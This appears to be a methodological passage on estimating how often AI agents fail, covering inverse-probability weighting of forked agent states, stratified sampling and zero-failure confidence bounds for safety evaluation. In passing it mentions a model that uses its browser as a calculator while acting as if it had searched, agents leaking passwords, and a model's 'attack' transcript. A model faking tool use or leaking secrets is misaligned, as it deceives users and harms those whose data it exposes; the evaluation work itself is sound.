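
OpenAI has tested a more representative way of choosing starting points. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often a new model would misbehave after its public release. They drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, kept each conversation up to the chosen message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies as their forecast. After the release, they compared it with the rate of the same kinds of misbehaviour in real use.

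The baseline was OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which also come from real conversations but which staff collected because they had led earlier models to misbehave. The comparison is therefore directly between representative and chosen starting points. Where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, predictions from the random conversations were right about whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, and predictions from the challenging prompts were right in 7 of 13. Part of the difference may arise because the challenging prompts were chosen in hindsight. A new model can look better on prompts where an old model failed merely because it fails on other prompts. With only 13 cases, the size of the advantage is uncertain.

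The random conversations also gave usable estimates of the rates themselves. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, which differed greatly between categories. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. But among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, the forecasts were closer to the real rate than that assumption in 8.

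Representative starting points don't give accurate rates if the continuations are unrealistic. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations. The starting points were therefore right, and only the software around the model differed from real use. They concluded that this difference caused most of the largest errors, and that without it the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

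Forecast accuracy still depended on the starting conversations. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average when the researchers used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. As OpenAI notes on its alignment blog, a model's behaviour always depends on the context that elicits it, and people's use of AI has changed since the WildChat conversations were collected.

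This method is simpler than forking an agent because it regenerates only one reply. It estimates a rate per user message, so long conversations count for more. That is not a problem here because the real rates are also per user message.

Random sampling is weakest for very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing one. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could include more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then correct the estimate for the resulting bias.

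## Reweighting forks by known selection probabilities

In 1952, Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published a correction in survey statistics of the kind that Williams and colleagues suggest. It also works for forks if the evaluator selects states by a random draw in which every eligible state has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

### Weighting each fork by the inverse of its chance

Start with a list of N eligible states, one from each natural run, all taken at the same step. Give state i a selection probability qᵢ, and let a random number generator draw it with that probability. Sᵢ is 1 if the state is drawn and 0 otherwise. The evaluator forks each drawn state once and sets Yᵢ to 1 if the fork fails and 0 if it doesn't. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the failure rate is

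(1/N) × Σ SᵢYᵢ / qᵢ.

A failure from a state with a 5% chance of selection counts 20 times, because on average 19 similar states missed the draw for each one that got in. The proof that the estimate is unbiased takes two lines:

E[SᵢYᵢ / qᵢ] = qᵢ × V(hᵢ) / qᵢ = V(hᵢ), since the draw and the fork use separate random numbers.

The average over the list is therefore the mean of V, which equals p on average over natural runs.

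The proof holds regardless of how the evaluator chose the probabilities. The evaluator can base them on a monitor's score, a reviewer's hunch, or even how the logged run ended. Using the outcome to decide which states are on the list causes bias, but once the list is fixed, the evaluator can safely use the outcome to set the probabilities.

In the earlier example of 10,000 runs, the monitor flagged 200 states with a V of 20%, and V averaged 0.1% in the other 9,800. Suppose the evaluator stopped every run at the checked step to save compute, so nobody knows how the runs would have ended. The evaluator now forks every flagged state and forks each of the others with 5% probability.

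| State | Number | q | Average forks | Average failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 1 | 200 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 9,800 | 0.05 | 490 | 0.49 | 20 | 9.8 |
| All | 10,000 | | 690 | 40.49 | | 49.8 |

The weighted failures come to 49.8 per 10,000, which is the true rate of 0.498%. Without the weights, the same forks would give 5.9%.

The 0.49 failures among the unflagged states is an average across evaluations. In 61% of evaluations there will be none, and the estimate will be around 0.40%. In 30% there will be one, which adds 20 weighted failures and raises the estimate to about 0.60%. In the remaining 9% there will be two or more.

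With one fork per drawn state, each state adds V/q − V² to the variance of the weighted total. If V is the same within each group, the flagged states add 32 in total and the unflagged states, which rarely fail, add 196. The total variance is therefore 228, which gives a standard error of 15.1 failures per 10,000, or 0.15 percentage points.

Matching this precision would take about 2,100 new natural runs, three times the number of forks, each started from the beginning. But if all 10,000 original runs had finished and the evaluator had graded them, counting the failures would give a standard error of 0.07 points. The method is useful when finishing or grading every run is impractical, or when the evaluator wants to change something about the continuations.

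When no unflagged fork fails, the standard error calculated from the observed forks understates the uncertainty. It will be about 0.06 percentage points, because a group with no failures appears to have no variance. But 490 forks without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 0.6% in that group, which would put p at about 1%.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

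The draw will select about 490 unflagged states, give or take 22, so the weights of all the drawn states add up to 10,000 only on average. A common variant, named after the statistician Jaroslav Hájek, divides by the actual sum:

Σ(SᵢYᵢ / qᵢ) / Σ(Sᵢ / qᵢ).

This matters most when the outcome is common. Suppose the evaluator uses the same forks to estimate the success rate, which is 99.5%. If the draw selects 512 unflagged states, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is about 104%. Dividing by the sum of the weights reduces the standard error from 4.3 points to 0.15 and makes the estimated success and failure rates add up to 100%.

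The variant has a small bias because its denominator is random too. According to *Worth Weighting?* (2017), a paper on survey experiments, this bias shrinks proportionally as the expected sample size grows and is usually negligible, though it could be large if the weights and outcomes are strongly related. In the 10,000-run example, the bias is less than 0.001 percentage points.

Normalising the weights usually reduces the spread, but *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) notes that it doesn't always. In the example, it raises the standard error of the failure rate from 0.151 to 0.152 points. The choice makes little difference for rare failures. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026), which uses a sample of checked cases to correct for measurement error, uses the normalised version when some cases are more likely to be checked than others, giving up exact unbiasedness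 for lower variance. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (2021) explains that the simulation literature calls the unnormalised estimator importance sampling and the normalised one self-normalised importance sampling.

### Starting from a prediction

The Horvitz–Thompson estimate uses nothing about the states that missed the draw, even if the evaluator has a good idea of how dangerous they are. The difference estimator makes use of such knowledge. It requires a predicted failure rate d for every state on the list, perhaps derived from a monitor's score, and gives each state the value

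d + (S/q)(Y − d).

States that are not drawn keep their predicted values. For each drawn state, we add a correction for the prediction's error, multiplied by 1/q. The estimate of p is the average of the resulting values across all states, drawn or not.

For example, suppose a state has a predicted failure rate of 0.3, a true V of 0.5 and a 10% chance of selection. Nine times out of ten, the evaluator doesn't fork it and the estimate is 0.3. If the evaluator does fork it, the estimate is 0.3 + 10 × 0.7 = 7.3 when the fork fails and 0.3 − 10 × 0.3 = −2.7 when it doesn't. Neither is a valid probability, but the estimates average 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 7.3 − 0.5 × 2.7) = 0.5, which equals the true V.

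A bad prediction therefore causes no bias, but it does affect the spread. With one fork per drawn state, the variance of a state's value is

V(1 − V)/q + (1/q − 1)(d − V)².

The first term comes from randomness in the fork's outcome, which no prediction can reduce, and the second comes from the prediction's error. Setting d to zero everywhere gives the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, so predictions help only if they are closer to V than zero is.

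In the 10,000-run example, nearly all the variance comes from randomness in the fork outcomes, and the standard error would still be 0.15 points with perfect predictions. Predictions help more when V differs widely among states that are unlikely to be drawn. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 states have a V of 90%, the rest have a V of 1%, and each state has a 10% chance of selection. The standard error is 2.2 points without predictions and 1.2 points with perfect ones. If the predictions are reversed, with 1% for the dangerous states and 90% for the safe ones, the standard error is 8.5 points.

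By the variance formula, forks are most useful where the predictor's expected error is largest, so *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) sets the chance of checking a case in proportion to that error. This differs from forking whatever looks most suspicious. A state that a monitor correctly predicts will fail 99% of the time is only a fifth as likely to be forked as one it correctly predicts will fail half the time, because the first state's outcome will rarely be a surprise.

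### A test on agents that search for evidence

Renwei Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, applied the difference estimator to restored agent states. Their agent searches, reads passages and checks claims to answer questions that require several linked facts. They wanted to measure how much each decision contributed to the final answer and use that to train the agent.

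To measure this for one decision, they restore the state before it twice. The agent's actual choice goes into one branch and a different choice into the other, and the same version of the agent finishes both. A branch scores 1 if the final answer is correct and cites the complete evidence, and 0 otherwise. The difference between the two scores is D, and its expected value, Δ, is the decision's "credit". Running both branches for every decision would cost too much, so they proceed as follows:

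1. A predictor trained on earlier batches gives every decision a provisional credit, d. Its predictions for a batch are frozen before any of that batch's replays begin, so they can't depend on the results that will correct them.
2. A formula gives each decision a selection probability between 0.05 and 1. The probability is higher if the prediction is likely to be wrong, if the decision matters more for training, and if the replay is cheap.
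3. The software draws each decision independently and logs the exact probability it used.
4. Every selected replay runs to completion, even if the batch goes over budget. Nobody can cancel a replay after seeing how it is going.
5. The estimated credit is d + (S/q)(D − d).

Meng and colleagues prove that this estimate has an expected value of Δ and a variance of σ²/q + (1/q − 1)(d − Δ)², where σ² is the variance of D. This generalizes the formula above.

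They tested the accuracy in an artificial environment with 2,000 decision points, which is small enough to enumerate every possible future and calculate the exact credit. They repeated the replay procedure 256 times at each point and compared the average estimate with the exact value:

| Method | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| Predictor alone | 0.1160 |
| Inverse weights without a predictor | 0.0690 |
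| Corrected predictor, adaptive probabilities | 0.0666 |
| Corrected predictor, equal probabilities | 0.0649 |

Correcting the predictor reduced its error by more than 40%. The adaptive probabilities did slightly worse than equal ones on this measure, but they were designed to make training updates more accurate, and they reduced the squared error of those updates by 7%. Elaborate probabilities may therefore not beat equal ones when an evaluator wants a simple average.

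Averaging over 256 repetitions also makes the corrected estimates look more precise than they would be in practice. If their remaining error is mostly sampling noise, the error from a single round would be about 16 times as large, or roughly 1, for a quantity that lies between −1 and 1. The uncorrected prediction would then be far more accurate for any one decision. The correction is useful for averages over many states, such as a failure rate, because averaging cancels out the noise but would not remove the predictor's bias.

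The paper does not estimate failure rates, but its method can be adapted to do so by replacing D with Y, the result of a single fork, and Δ with V. The proof still holds because it only requires that the measured result be right on average and that the draw be independent of it. Restoring the states may be harder. Meng and colleagues found no mismatches in almost 40,000 checked restorations, but their agent used a local search service with four kinds of action, which is much simpler than a sandboxed computer with running programs.

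The training results are less direct evidence. The agent trained with inverse weights gave correct answers with complete evidence to 56.7% of the questions in HotpotQA, a standard test. An agent trained with the same access to replays, but without the inverse weights in its updates, did so for 52.5%. However, when both methods made a single update from identical data, the difference was too small to detect.

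### Keeping the weights under control

Small selection probabilities occasionally produce very large corrections. In 16,000 decisions from the same study, 99% of the predicted credits were within about 0.45 of zero. After correction, 1% of the estimates were beyond 7 and 0.1% were beyond 16. The largest 1% of contributions to the training update made up 26% of the total.

The problem can be much worse when failures are rare. Suppose the unflagged states in the 10,000-run example have a 0.1% chance of selection instead of 5%. Each selected failure among them then counts 1,000 times. In 99% of evaluations, no such failure is selected and the estimate is about 0.40%, while in the other 1% it is 10% or more. The estimate is still correct on average, but its standard error is 1 percentage point, twice the true failure rate.

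The simplest remedy is to set a minimum selection probability. When Meng and colleagues raised theirs from 0.02 to 0.10 without increasing the budget, the largest possible weight fell from 50 to 10 and the variance fell by 11%. A higher minimum leaves fewer forks for the states that look most informative, but it reduces the harm if the other states were misjudged.

Mixing two sampling rules has a similar effect. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, used survey data to estimate a presidential candidate's approval rate. They deliberately trained their predictor on a small dataset, which made it a poor judge of its own uncertainty. Checking the cases it was most uncertain about then gave less accurate results than checking cases at random, because some of the selection probabilities were extreme. Their solution is to give each case the probability

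(1 − ρ) × probability based on the score + ρ × uniform probability,

and to choose ρ from the data. In their test this beat both of the original rules. If the average probability is 5% and ρ is 0.5, no state has less than a 2.5% chance and no weight exceeds 40. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) tried a similar mixture in a simulation. For sampling based purely on uncertainty, the median choice was three-quarters uniform, so an evaluator with an untested monitor should probably rely on its scores only lightly.

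Some analysts wait until they see a huge weight and then cap it, which is called clipping. This brings bias back. If the true selection probability is q but the analyst divides by a larger number q̄, then, by a formula that Meng and colleagues derive for their own estimator, the bias for that state is

(1 − q/q̄)(d − V).

Without predictions, capping the weight of 20 at 10 halves the contribution of the unflagged states, and the average estimate in the 10,000-run example falls from 0.498% to 0.449%. The standard error also falls, from 0.15 to 0.09 points, so the capped estimate is usually closer to the truth. But the bias makes the agent look safer than it is, and it grows with the number of failures the monitor missed. If the unflagged states failed 0.5% of the time, the capped estimate would average 0.65% when the true rate was 0.89%. An evaluator who wants smaller weights should raise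 the low selection probabilities before the draw and divide by the raised values. Capping adds less bias when the predictions are good, because the bias is proportional to the prediction error.

The same formula applies to probabilities guessed afterwards. A reviewer who opened one in twenty of the ordinary transcripts may remember opening about one in ten, which gives the same 0.449% estimate. A guess of one in a hundred gives 0.89%. The forks look identical in both cases, so they can't show whether either guess is right.

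Recorded selection probabilities can be wrong even when the draw is run properly. If a tenth of all forks crash at random and drop out of the data, a state with a recorded probability of 5% had an actual probability of 4.5%. If long runs crash more often and also fail more often, the error differs between states and is harder to correct. A state may also be eligible for selection in two separate draws. If it has a 50% chance in a draw among nominated states and a separate 5% chance in a draw among all states, its probability of selection is 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 52.5%, and the evaluator should divide by that.

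### Failures that the sampling rarely reaches

Another way to see more failures is to change the agent. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a copy of a language model to produce a rare event more often. They weight each of the copy's outputs by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The estimate is unbiased if the copy can produce every instance of the event that the original can.

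The paper tests this method on more than 300 events, such as the appearance of a particular word, using two small models and independently calculated reference probabilities. In the settings where the reference values were easiest to verify, the method needed on average over 800 times less computation than ordinary sampling for events with probabilities below one in 10 million. The paper also explains how such a method can fail badly without any visible sign.

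Suppose an agent can leak a password by email or by uploading a file, and the altered copy has learned to do it by email. The copy now fails often, and its failures have similar weights, so the estimate looks stable. But the copy now uploads the password so rarely that most samples contain no uploads, so the estimate usually misses that kind of leak. When an upload does occasionally appear, its weight is enormous.

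The standard check is the effective sample size, which falls when the observed weights are very uneven. Yang and colleagues point out that when a kind of failure is missing from the sample, the true unevenness can be arbitrarily large while this check still looks good. Mean squared error, the usual accuracy score, can also mislead. For one word with a probability of about one in 10 billion, the estimates were widely scattered and systematically too low, yet this word showed the greatest improvement in mean squared error over ordinary sampling. An underestimate can be wrong by at most 100% of the true value, while an overestimate can be wrong by any amount.

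Events that can happen in many ways are especially difficult for the method. It reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of up to 2,090 when three given words had to appear in a fixed order, but only up to 196 when they could appear in any order, partly because the copy had to keep every order likely enough.

Drawing states according to a monitor's scores has the same weakness, with low-scoring states in place of the uploads. But here the evaluator can limit the damage by giving every state at least a 5% chance of selection, so that no weight exceeds 20. There is no such limit with an altered model, because its weights multiply from one token to the next. A 1% discrepancy at every token grows to a factor of more than 20,000 over 1,000 tokens. The tests used outputs of at most 50 tokens, and agent runs are far longer. For long runs, forking the unmodified agent from states chosen by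 a weighted draw is probably safer, although the evaluator can only start from states that some logged run has reached.

### Making human picks usable

Tax authorities face a similar problem. They want to audit the returns that look most suspicious, but they also need to know how much tax goes unpaid overall. The US Internal Revenue Service uses separate audits for the two purposes, including a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used past audits to test whether one set of audits could serve both purposes.

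In their method, a model predicts how much tax each return underpays and sorts the returns into groups with similar predictions. A lottery then picks a group, favouring the riskier ones, and selects a return at random within it. Inverse weights turn the results into an estimate for all taxpayers. In the simulation, each method chose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000:

| Choice of returns and method of estimation | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate |
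|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions, with a model-based estimate | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Risk-based lottery, with inverse weights | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Random choice | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

The lottery found 95% as much unpaid tax as always choosing the highest predictions, and it removed almost all the bias. But its estimates varied so much that a single one would typically be off by about 31%, compared with 19% for the biased estimate. Averaging several estimates reduces the spread but not the bias, so the lottery would be more accurate after about four independent repetitions. Henderson and colleagues also allow a minimum chance of selection for each group, which they use to reduce the spread.

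In a simpler arrangement that was also tried, the model picks most of the returns, a random draw picks the rest, and only the random ones count towards the estimate. This is easy to explain and needs no complicated weights, but it discards the information from the targeted audits. The estimate's spread was 37.4%.

Reviewers of agent transcripts could use a lottery in much the same way:

1. The evaluator lists the eligible states by a fixed rule, such as one state per run at step 10.
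2. Reviewers score as many of the states as they like from 0 to 3. They can go by instinct, and they can read how the runs ended.
3. A rule written in advance turns the scores into selection probabilities, for example 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%. States that nobody opened get 5%.
4. Software makes the draw and records the random seed and every probability.
5. The evaluator forks all the drawn states and weights the results.

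Reviewers can still fork the states they care about most. A state with the highest score is certain to be forked, and its result has a weight of 1. The random draw is mainly for states that nobody found interesting, because the estimate needs some of those too. If a nominated state with a lower score isn't drawn, the reviewer can fork it anyway out of curiosity, as long as the result is left out of the estimate.

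Reviewers have to finish scoring before the first results arrive. If several forks from database tasks fail, reviewers will want to add more database tasks, and nobody can say what chance of selection those states would have had if the first forks had gone differently. The evaluator can apply what the reviewers have learned to a second round, with new scores, a new draw and new forks.

Poor judgement by the reviewers then makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Suppose they give top scores to 200 harmless states in the 10,000-run example and overlook every dangerous one, so all the failures come from states with a 5% chance of being selected. The estimate will still average 0.498%, but its standard error will be about 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.15.

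## Stratified sampling of starting states

A lottery leaves the number of forks from each kind of state to chance. In stratified sampling, the evaluator sorts the states into groups called strata, decides how many to fork from each group, and picks that many at random. To estimate the overall failure rate, the evaluator averages the groups' failure rates, weighting each by how common the group is among natural runs.

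### The procedure and the estimate

With saved states from a set of natural runs, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose one eligible step in every run by a rule that ignores what happens later. The simplest rule is the same step for all runs. To cover early and late states, software can assign each run step 10, 40 or 100 at random.
2. Sort the states by monitor score, task and depth (how far into the run they are). Runs that finished before their assigned step form a separate group, which needs grading but no forks.
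3. Count the runs in every group, including the groups that interest nobody.
4. Draw states at random within each group and fork each of them once.
5. If a state can't be restored, draw a replacement from the same group.
6. Multiply each group's failure rate by its share of all runs and add up the results.

Shen and colleagues sorted their failed runs by length and by whether the agent had submitted an answer or run out of steps. They fixed their selection before making any forks, and replaced runs that couldn't be replayed with others from the same group. This preserves the mix of groups, but it doesn't help if the runs that can't be replayed are more dangerous than others in their group.

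If group h contains a share Wₕ of all runs, and xₕ of its nₕ forks fail, the estimate is

p̂ = Σ Wₕ × xₕ / nₕ.

This amounts to inverse-probability weighting with one weight per group. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that this estimate is unbiased for any grouping and any division of the budget, as long as every group gets at least one draw. They also tried giving each test question its own weight, based on how uncertain a cheaper model was about it. This failed to beat plain random sampling, because the cheaper model was often confident about questions that were hard for the tested model, and those questions got huge weights.

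The variance of the estimate is

Σ Wₕ² σₕ² / nₕ, where σₕ² = Vₕ(1 − Vₕ)

and Vₕ is the average V in the group. The formula holds even if V differs between states in the same group, because one fork from a randomly drawn state fails with probability Vₕ. Textbook versions, such as the one in Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, include a correction that reduces the variance to zero once every unit has been sampled. Forks need more care, since forking every state once still leaves the randomness of the forks themselves.

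### How to divide the forks

One more fork in group h reduces the variance by about Wₕ²σₕ²/nₕ². If this reduction is larger in one group than in another, the evaluator can improve the estimate by moving a fork between them. At the best division the reductions are equal, which means that Wₕσₕ/nₕ is the same for every group, so

nₕ should be proportional to Wₕσₕ.

This rule is called Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. A group gets more forks if it contains a larger share of the runs (Wₕ) or if its outcomes have a larger standard deviation (σₕ). With n forks in total, the variance of the estimate is (Σ Wₕσₕ)²/n.

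In the 10,000-run example, 2% of runs have a flag and a V of 20%, and the other 98% have a V of 0.1%. Suppose the evaluator can run 5,000 forks, each from a different state. Only 200 of the 10,000 runs have a flag, which is fewer than the rule requires, so the percentages here are shares of a much larger population. A real log would need about 51,000 runs to contain enough flagged states.

Neyman allocation divides the 5,000 forks in proportion to each group's share of states multiplied by its standard deviation, σ. This product is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 for the flagged group and 0.98 × 0.0316 = 0.031, almost four times as much, for the unflagged group. Flagged states therefore get 1,026 forks and unflagged states get 3,974.

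| Division of 5,000 forks | Flagged | Unflagged | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | about 100 | about 4,900 | 0.100 |
| In proportion to the groups' shares | 100 | 4,900 | 0.091 |
| Equal numbers | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.064 |
| Neyman allocation | 1,026 | 3,974 | 0.055 |
| Mostly flagged | 4,500 | 500 | 0.139 |

Simple random sampling would need about 16,300 forks to match the precision of Neyman allocation with 5,000. An evaluator looking for failures might put most of the 5,000 forks in the flagged group, but if fewer than about 1,000 start from unflagged states, the estimate is less precise than if the evaluator had ignored the monitor.

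The best division uses nearly 80% of the forks on unflagged states, which an evaluator may find hard to accept because those forks yield only 2% of the failures. On average, the 1,026 flagged forks produce 205 failures and the 3,974 unflagged ones produce four. But those four failures determine the estimate for 98% of all runs. The monitor still directs the search, since a flagged state is about 13 times as likely to be forked as an unflagged one.

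*Stratified Sampling for Quasi-Probability Decompositions* (2026), a paper on quantum computing, shows that Neyman allocation is never worse than dividing the forks in proportion to the groups' shares. The paper still concentrates on proportional allocation, which needs only the shares. Proportional allocation is a safe choice for an evaluator who has no idea how often the groups fail, but in this example it gives up most of the gain.

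If the log has only 10,000 runs, the rule requires five times as many flagged states as the log contains. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) covers this problem for ordinary sampling, where no unit can be used twice. The usual solution is to sample every unit in the group and use the rest of the budget on other groups. Forking all 200 flagged states once and 4,800 unflagged states once gives a standard error of 0.072 points. But an evaluator can fork a state repeatedly, and forking each flagged state five times brings the standard error back to 0.055 points if all flagged states have the same V.

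The shares may also be uncertain. Another 10,000 runs might contain 185 or 215 flagged states instead of 200. Including this uncertainty raises the standard error from 0.055 to 0.062 points. Forking more states can't reduce this part of the error, but monitoring more natural runs can, even if nobody forks them.

### Costs, guesses and pilot samples

Some forks cost more than others, for example because they run longer or a person has to grade them. If a fork from group h costs cₕ, the best number of forks from that group is proportional to Wₕσₕ/√cₕ. Morikawa and colleagues give this rule, and *Index-Assisted Stratified Sampling for Online Aggregation* (2026) derives it for database queries. Suppose a flagged fork costs four times as much as an unflagged one, and the budget would pay for 5,000 unflagged forks. The evaluator should make about 426 flagged forks and 3,297 unflagged ones, which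 gives a standard error of 0.066 points. Ignoring the difference in cost would raise the standard error only to 0.070, so rough cost figures are good enough.

The rule also requires the spreads, which depend on the failure rates the evaluator is trying to measure. Rough guesses are enough here too. If unflagged states fail 0.1% of the time and the evaluator guesses 1% or 0.01%, the standard error rises only from 0.055 to 0.061 points.

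A guess of zero is far more damaging, because the rule then gives the unflagged group no forks. A small pilot sample can easily lead to this guess. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, there is a 90% chance that 100 pilot forks will include no failures.

Morikawa and colleagues tested methods that rely on tiny pilot samples. Their artificial test had five groups, with error rates from 2% to 35%. One method used the pilot to divide the whole remaining budget, and its mean squared error reached 38 times that of a baseline method given each group's true spread. Another updated its estimates after every observation and always sampled the group that seemed most useful. Its mean squared error reached 79 times the baseline. Dividing the budget equally never produced more than 1.5 times the baseline error.

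Their own method stayed within about 15% of the ideal. For each group, it draws a random value from the range of spreads consistent with the data, then samples the group where that value implies the largest gain. It therefore still samples groups that have shown no errors so far. They also recommend a minimum quota for every group, so that small groups aren't neglected for the sake of the overall average.

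A simpler precaution is to count half a failure in any group that had none. In the example, 100 clean pilot forks would then give an estimated rate of 0.5%, and dividing the forks accordingly gives a standard error of 0.058 points. The active-testing method of Liu and colleagues similarly adds a constant to every guessed spread. They guess the spreads from the cheaper model's ten answers to each question. On one standard test, proportional division had 91% of the mean squared error of plain random sampling, their division had 84%, and a division based on the true spreads had 83%. An evaluator of agents might get similar guesses from an older model's failures in each group.

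Counting the pilot forks towards the final estimate can cause bias. Suppose the unflagged group's true failure rate is 0.1%, and the evaluator makes 100 pilot forks there, stops if none fail, and otherwise continues to 3,974 in total. The estimate for the group averages only 0.012%, because nine times out of ten no pilot fork fails and the evaluator records a rate of zero. The evaluator can avoid this bias by estimating the rates only from new forks, or by averaging the pilot and new results with weights chosen in advance.

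### When no unflagged fork fails

Suppose the evaluator forks 3,000 different unflagged states and none of the forks fail. If the group's true failure rate were v, the chance of this would be (1 − v)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on v. The usual shortcut for this bound is to divide three by the number of forks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a rate of 0.1% at the same confidence level takes just over 2,995 independent trials without a failure, and ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000.

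The unflagged group's maximum possible contribution to the overall failure rate can exceed that of all the failures the evaluator has seen. Suppose a monitor flags one run in 1,000, and forks from flagged states fail 20% of the time. The flagged group adds 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate, while the unflagged group may add between zero and 0.1 percentage points. The total could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.12%, and forking more flagged states would not narrow this range.

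Adding separate 95% bounds for the two groups guarantees only 90% confidence in the total. To guarantee 95%, the evaluator can use a 97.5% bound for each group, which raises the unflagged group's bound from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Dividing the unflagged group further can make the bound much looser if the evaluator averages the subgroups' separate bounds. If ten equal subgroups each have 300 clean forks, each has an upper bound of about 1%, so the average is also about 1%. But if all ten failure rates were that high, 3,000 clean forks would be very unlikely. Since the forks are spread in proportion to the subgroups' sizes, the evaluator can pool them and keep the bound of 0.1%.

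An evaluator who samples some subgroups less heavily can't simply pool the forks. Suppose half of the unflagged states get only 500 of the 3,000 forks. All the failures could be in that half, where the upper bound is 0.6%, so the bound for the whole group is 0.3%. In general, the bound for the whole group is about three times the largest ratio of a subgroup's share of the group to its number of forks.

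### More states or more forks from each

Restoring a state takes work, so an evaluator may prefer to restore a few states and fork each many times. This gives precise values of V for those states, but it is an inefficient way to estimate the average for a group.

With k forks from each state, the variance is larger than with the same number of forks from different states by the factor

1 + (k − 1)ρ.

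Survey researchers call this factor the design effect. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between states. It is zero if every state has the same V, and one if every state either always fails or never fails.

For example, suppose a quarter of the flagged states have a V of 65% and the others have a V of 5%. The average is 20% and ρ is 0.42. An evaluator with 1,000 forks could divide them in several ways:

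| States | Forks from each | Design effect | Standard error of the group's rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 50 | 21.7 | 5.9 |

The thousand forks from 20 states give only about as much precision as 46 forks, each from a different state. Even with unlimited forks from the same 20 states, the standard error would be 5.8 points, because the evaluator might have drawn too many or too few dangerous states.

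Anthropic paused the transcript of Mythos 5's attack at many points and asked the model whether its actions might do real harm. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time right after dangerous actions and 17% of the time after others. Anthropic notes that taking more samples from the same actions would barely make this comparison more precise, because such samples are highly correlated. These samples were answers to questions, but the same statistics apply when samples are scored for failure.

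The correlation is easy to overlook when calculating a standard error. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. The standard error was 2.5 percentage points when they treated the 400 results as independent and 7.3 when they accounted for the differences between tasks.

Agents' results do seem strongly correlated. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) had two older models attempt questions from GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, 64 times each. The correlation between attempts at the same question ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty. The coding agent that Shen and colleagues studied solved 77 of 150 tasks in all eight attempts and 28 in none. By comparison, *German health interview and examination survey for adults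 (DEGS)* assumed correlations of only 0.005 to 0.036 between people from the same place, and the survey's designers still preferred adding places to examining more people in each.

These agent figures are for whole runs, which correspond to forks from step 0. Over all runs, ρ never falls from one step to the next, because the outcome becomes more settled, and it reaches one at the end. Repeated forks from late states therefore tend to add especially little information about the average. Grouping states by a good monitor score helps because states in the same group differ less.

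Several forks per state can still make sense if restoring a state is expensive. The best number is roughly

k = √[(cost of restoring a state / cost of a fork) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If restoring a state takes nine times the resources of a fork and ρ is 0.42, this gives three or four forks per state. The evaluator also needs at least two forks from some states to estimate ρ.

Correlation also weakens the zero-failure bound. Suppose the 3,000 clean forks came from 300 unflagged states, ten from each, and ρ is 0.3. Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly, and one common model, the beta-binomial, gives a bound of 0.23%. Dividing the number of forks by the design effect, 3.7, gives the equivalent of 811 independent forks and a bound of 0.37%, but Kaur warns against putting such an adjusted number into the exact formula. Without any failures, the evaluator can't estimate ρ from the data. The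 only bound that holds for every ρ is 1%, which comes from treating each state as a single trial.

### Outcomes that the log already contains

Every finished run in the log supplies one outcome without forking. If the eligible step and the groups depend only on what happened up to that point, the original ending is a draw with probability V(h), just like a fork. The evaluator can use this ending if the log has enough information for a grader to detect the failure.

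These outcomes can change which states are most worth forking. Suppose all 10,000 runs in the example finished and somebody graded them. The unflagged group would then have 9,800 outcomes and the flagged group 200. Neyman allocation would pair the 9,800 with about 2,500 flagged outcomes, so roughly the first 2,300 forks should start from flagged states.

Forking each flagged state five times, for 1,000 forks in total, reduces the standard error of the overall rate from 0.070 to 0.048 percentage points if every flagged state has a V of 20%. If V is 65% for some flagged states and 5% for the rest, as in the earlier example, the same forks reduce it only to 0.058. These figures include the uncertainty about how many runs get flagged.

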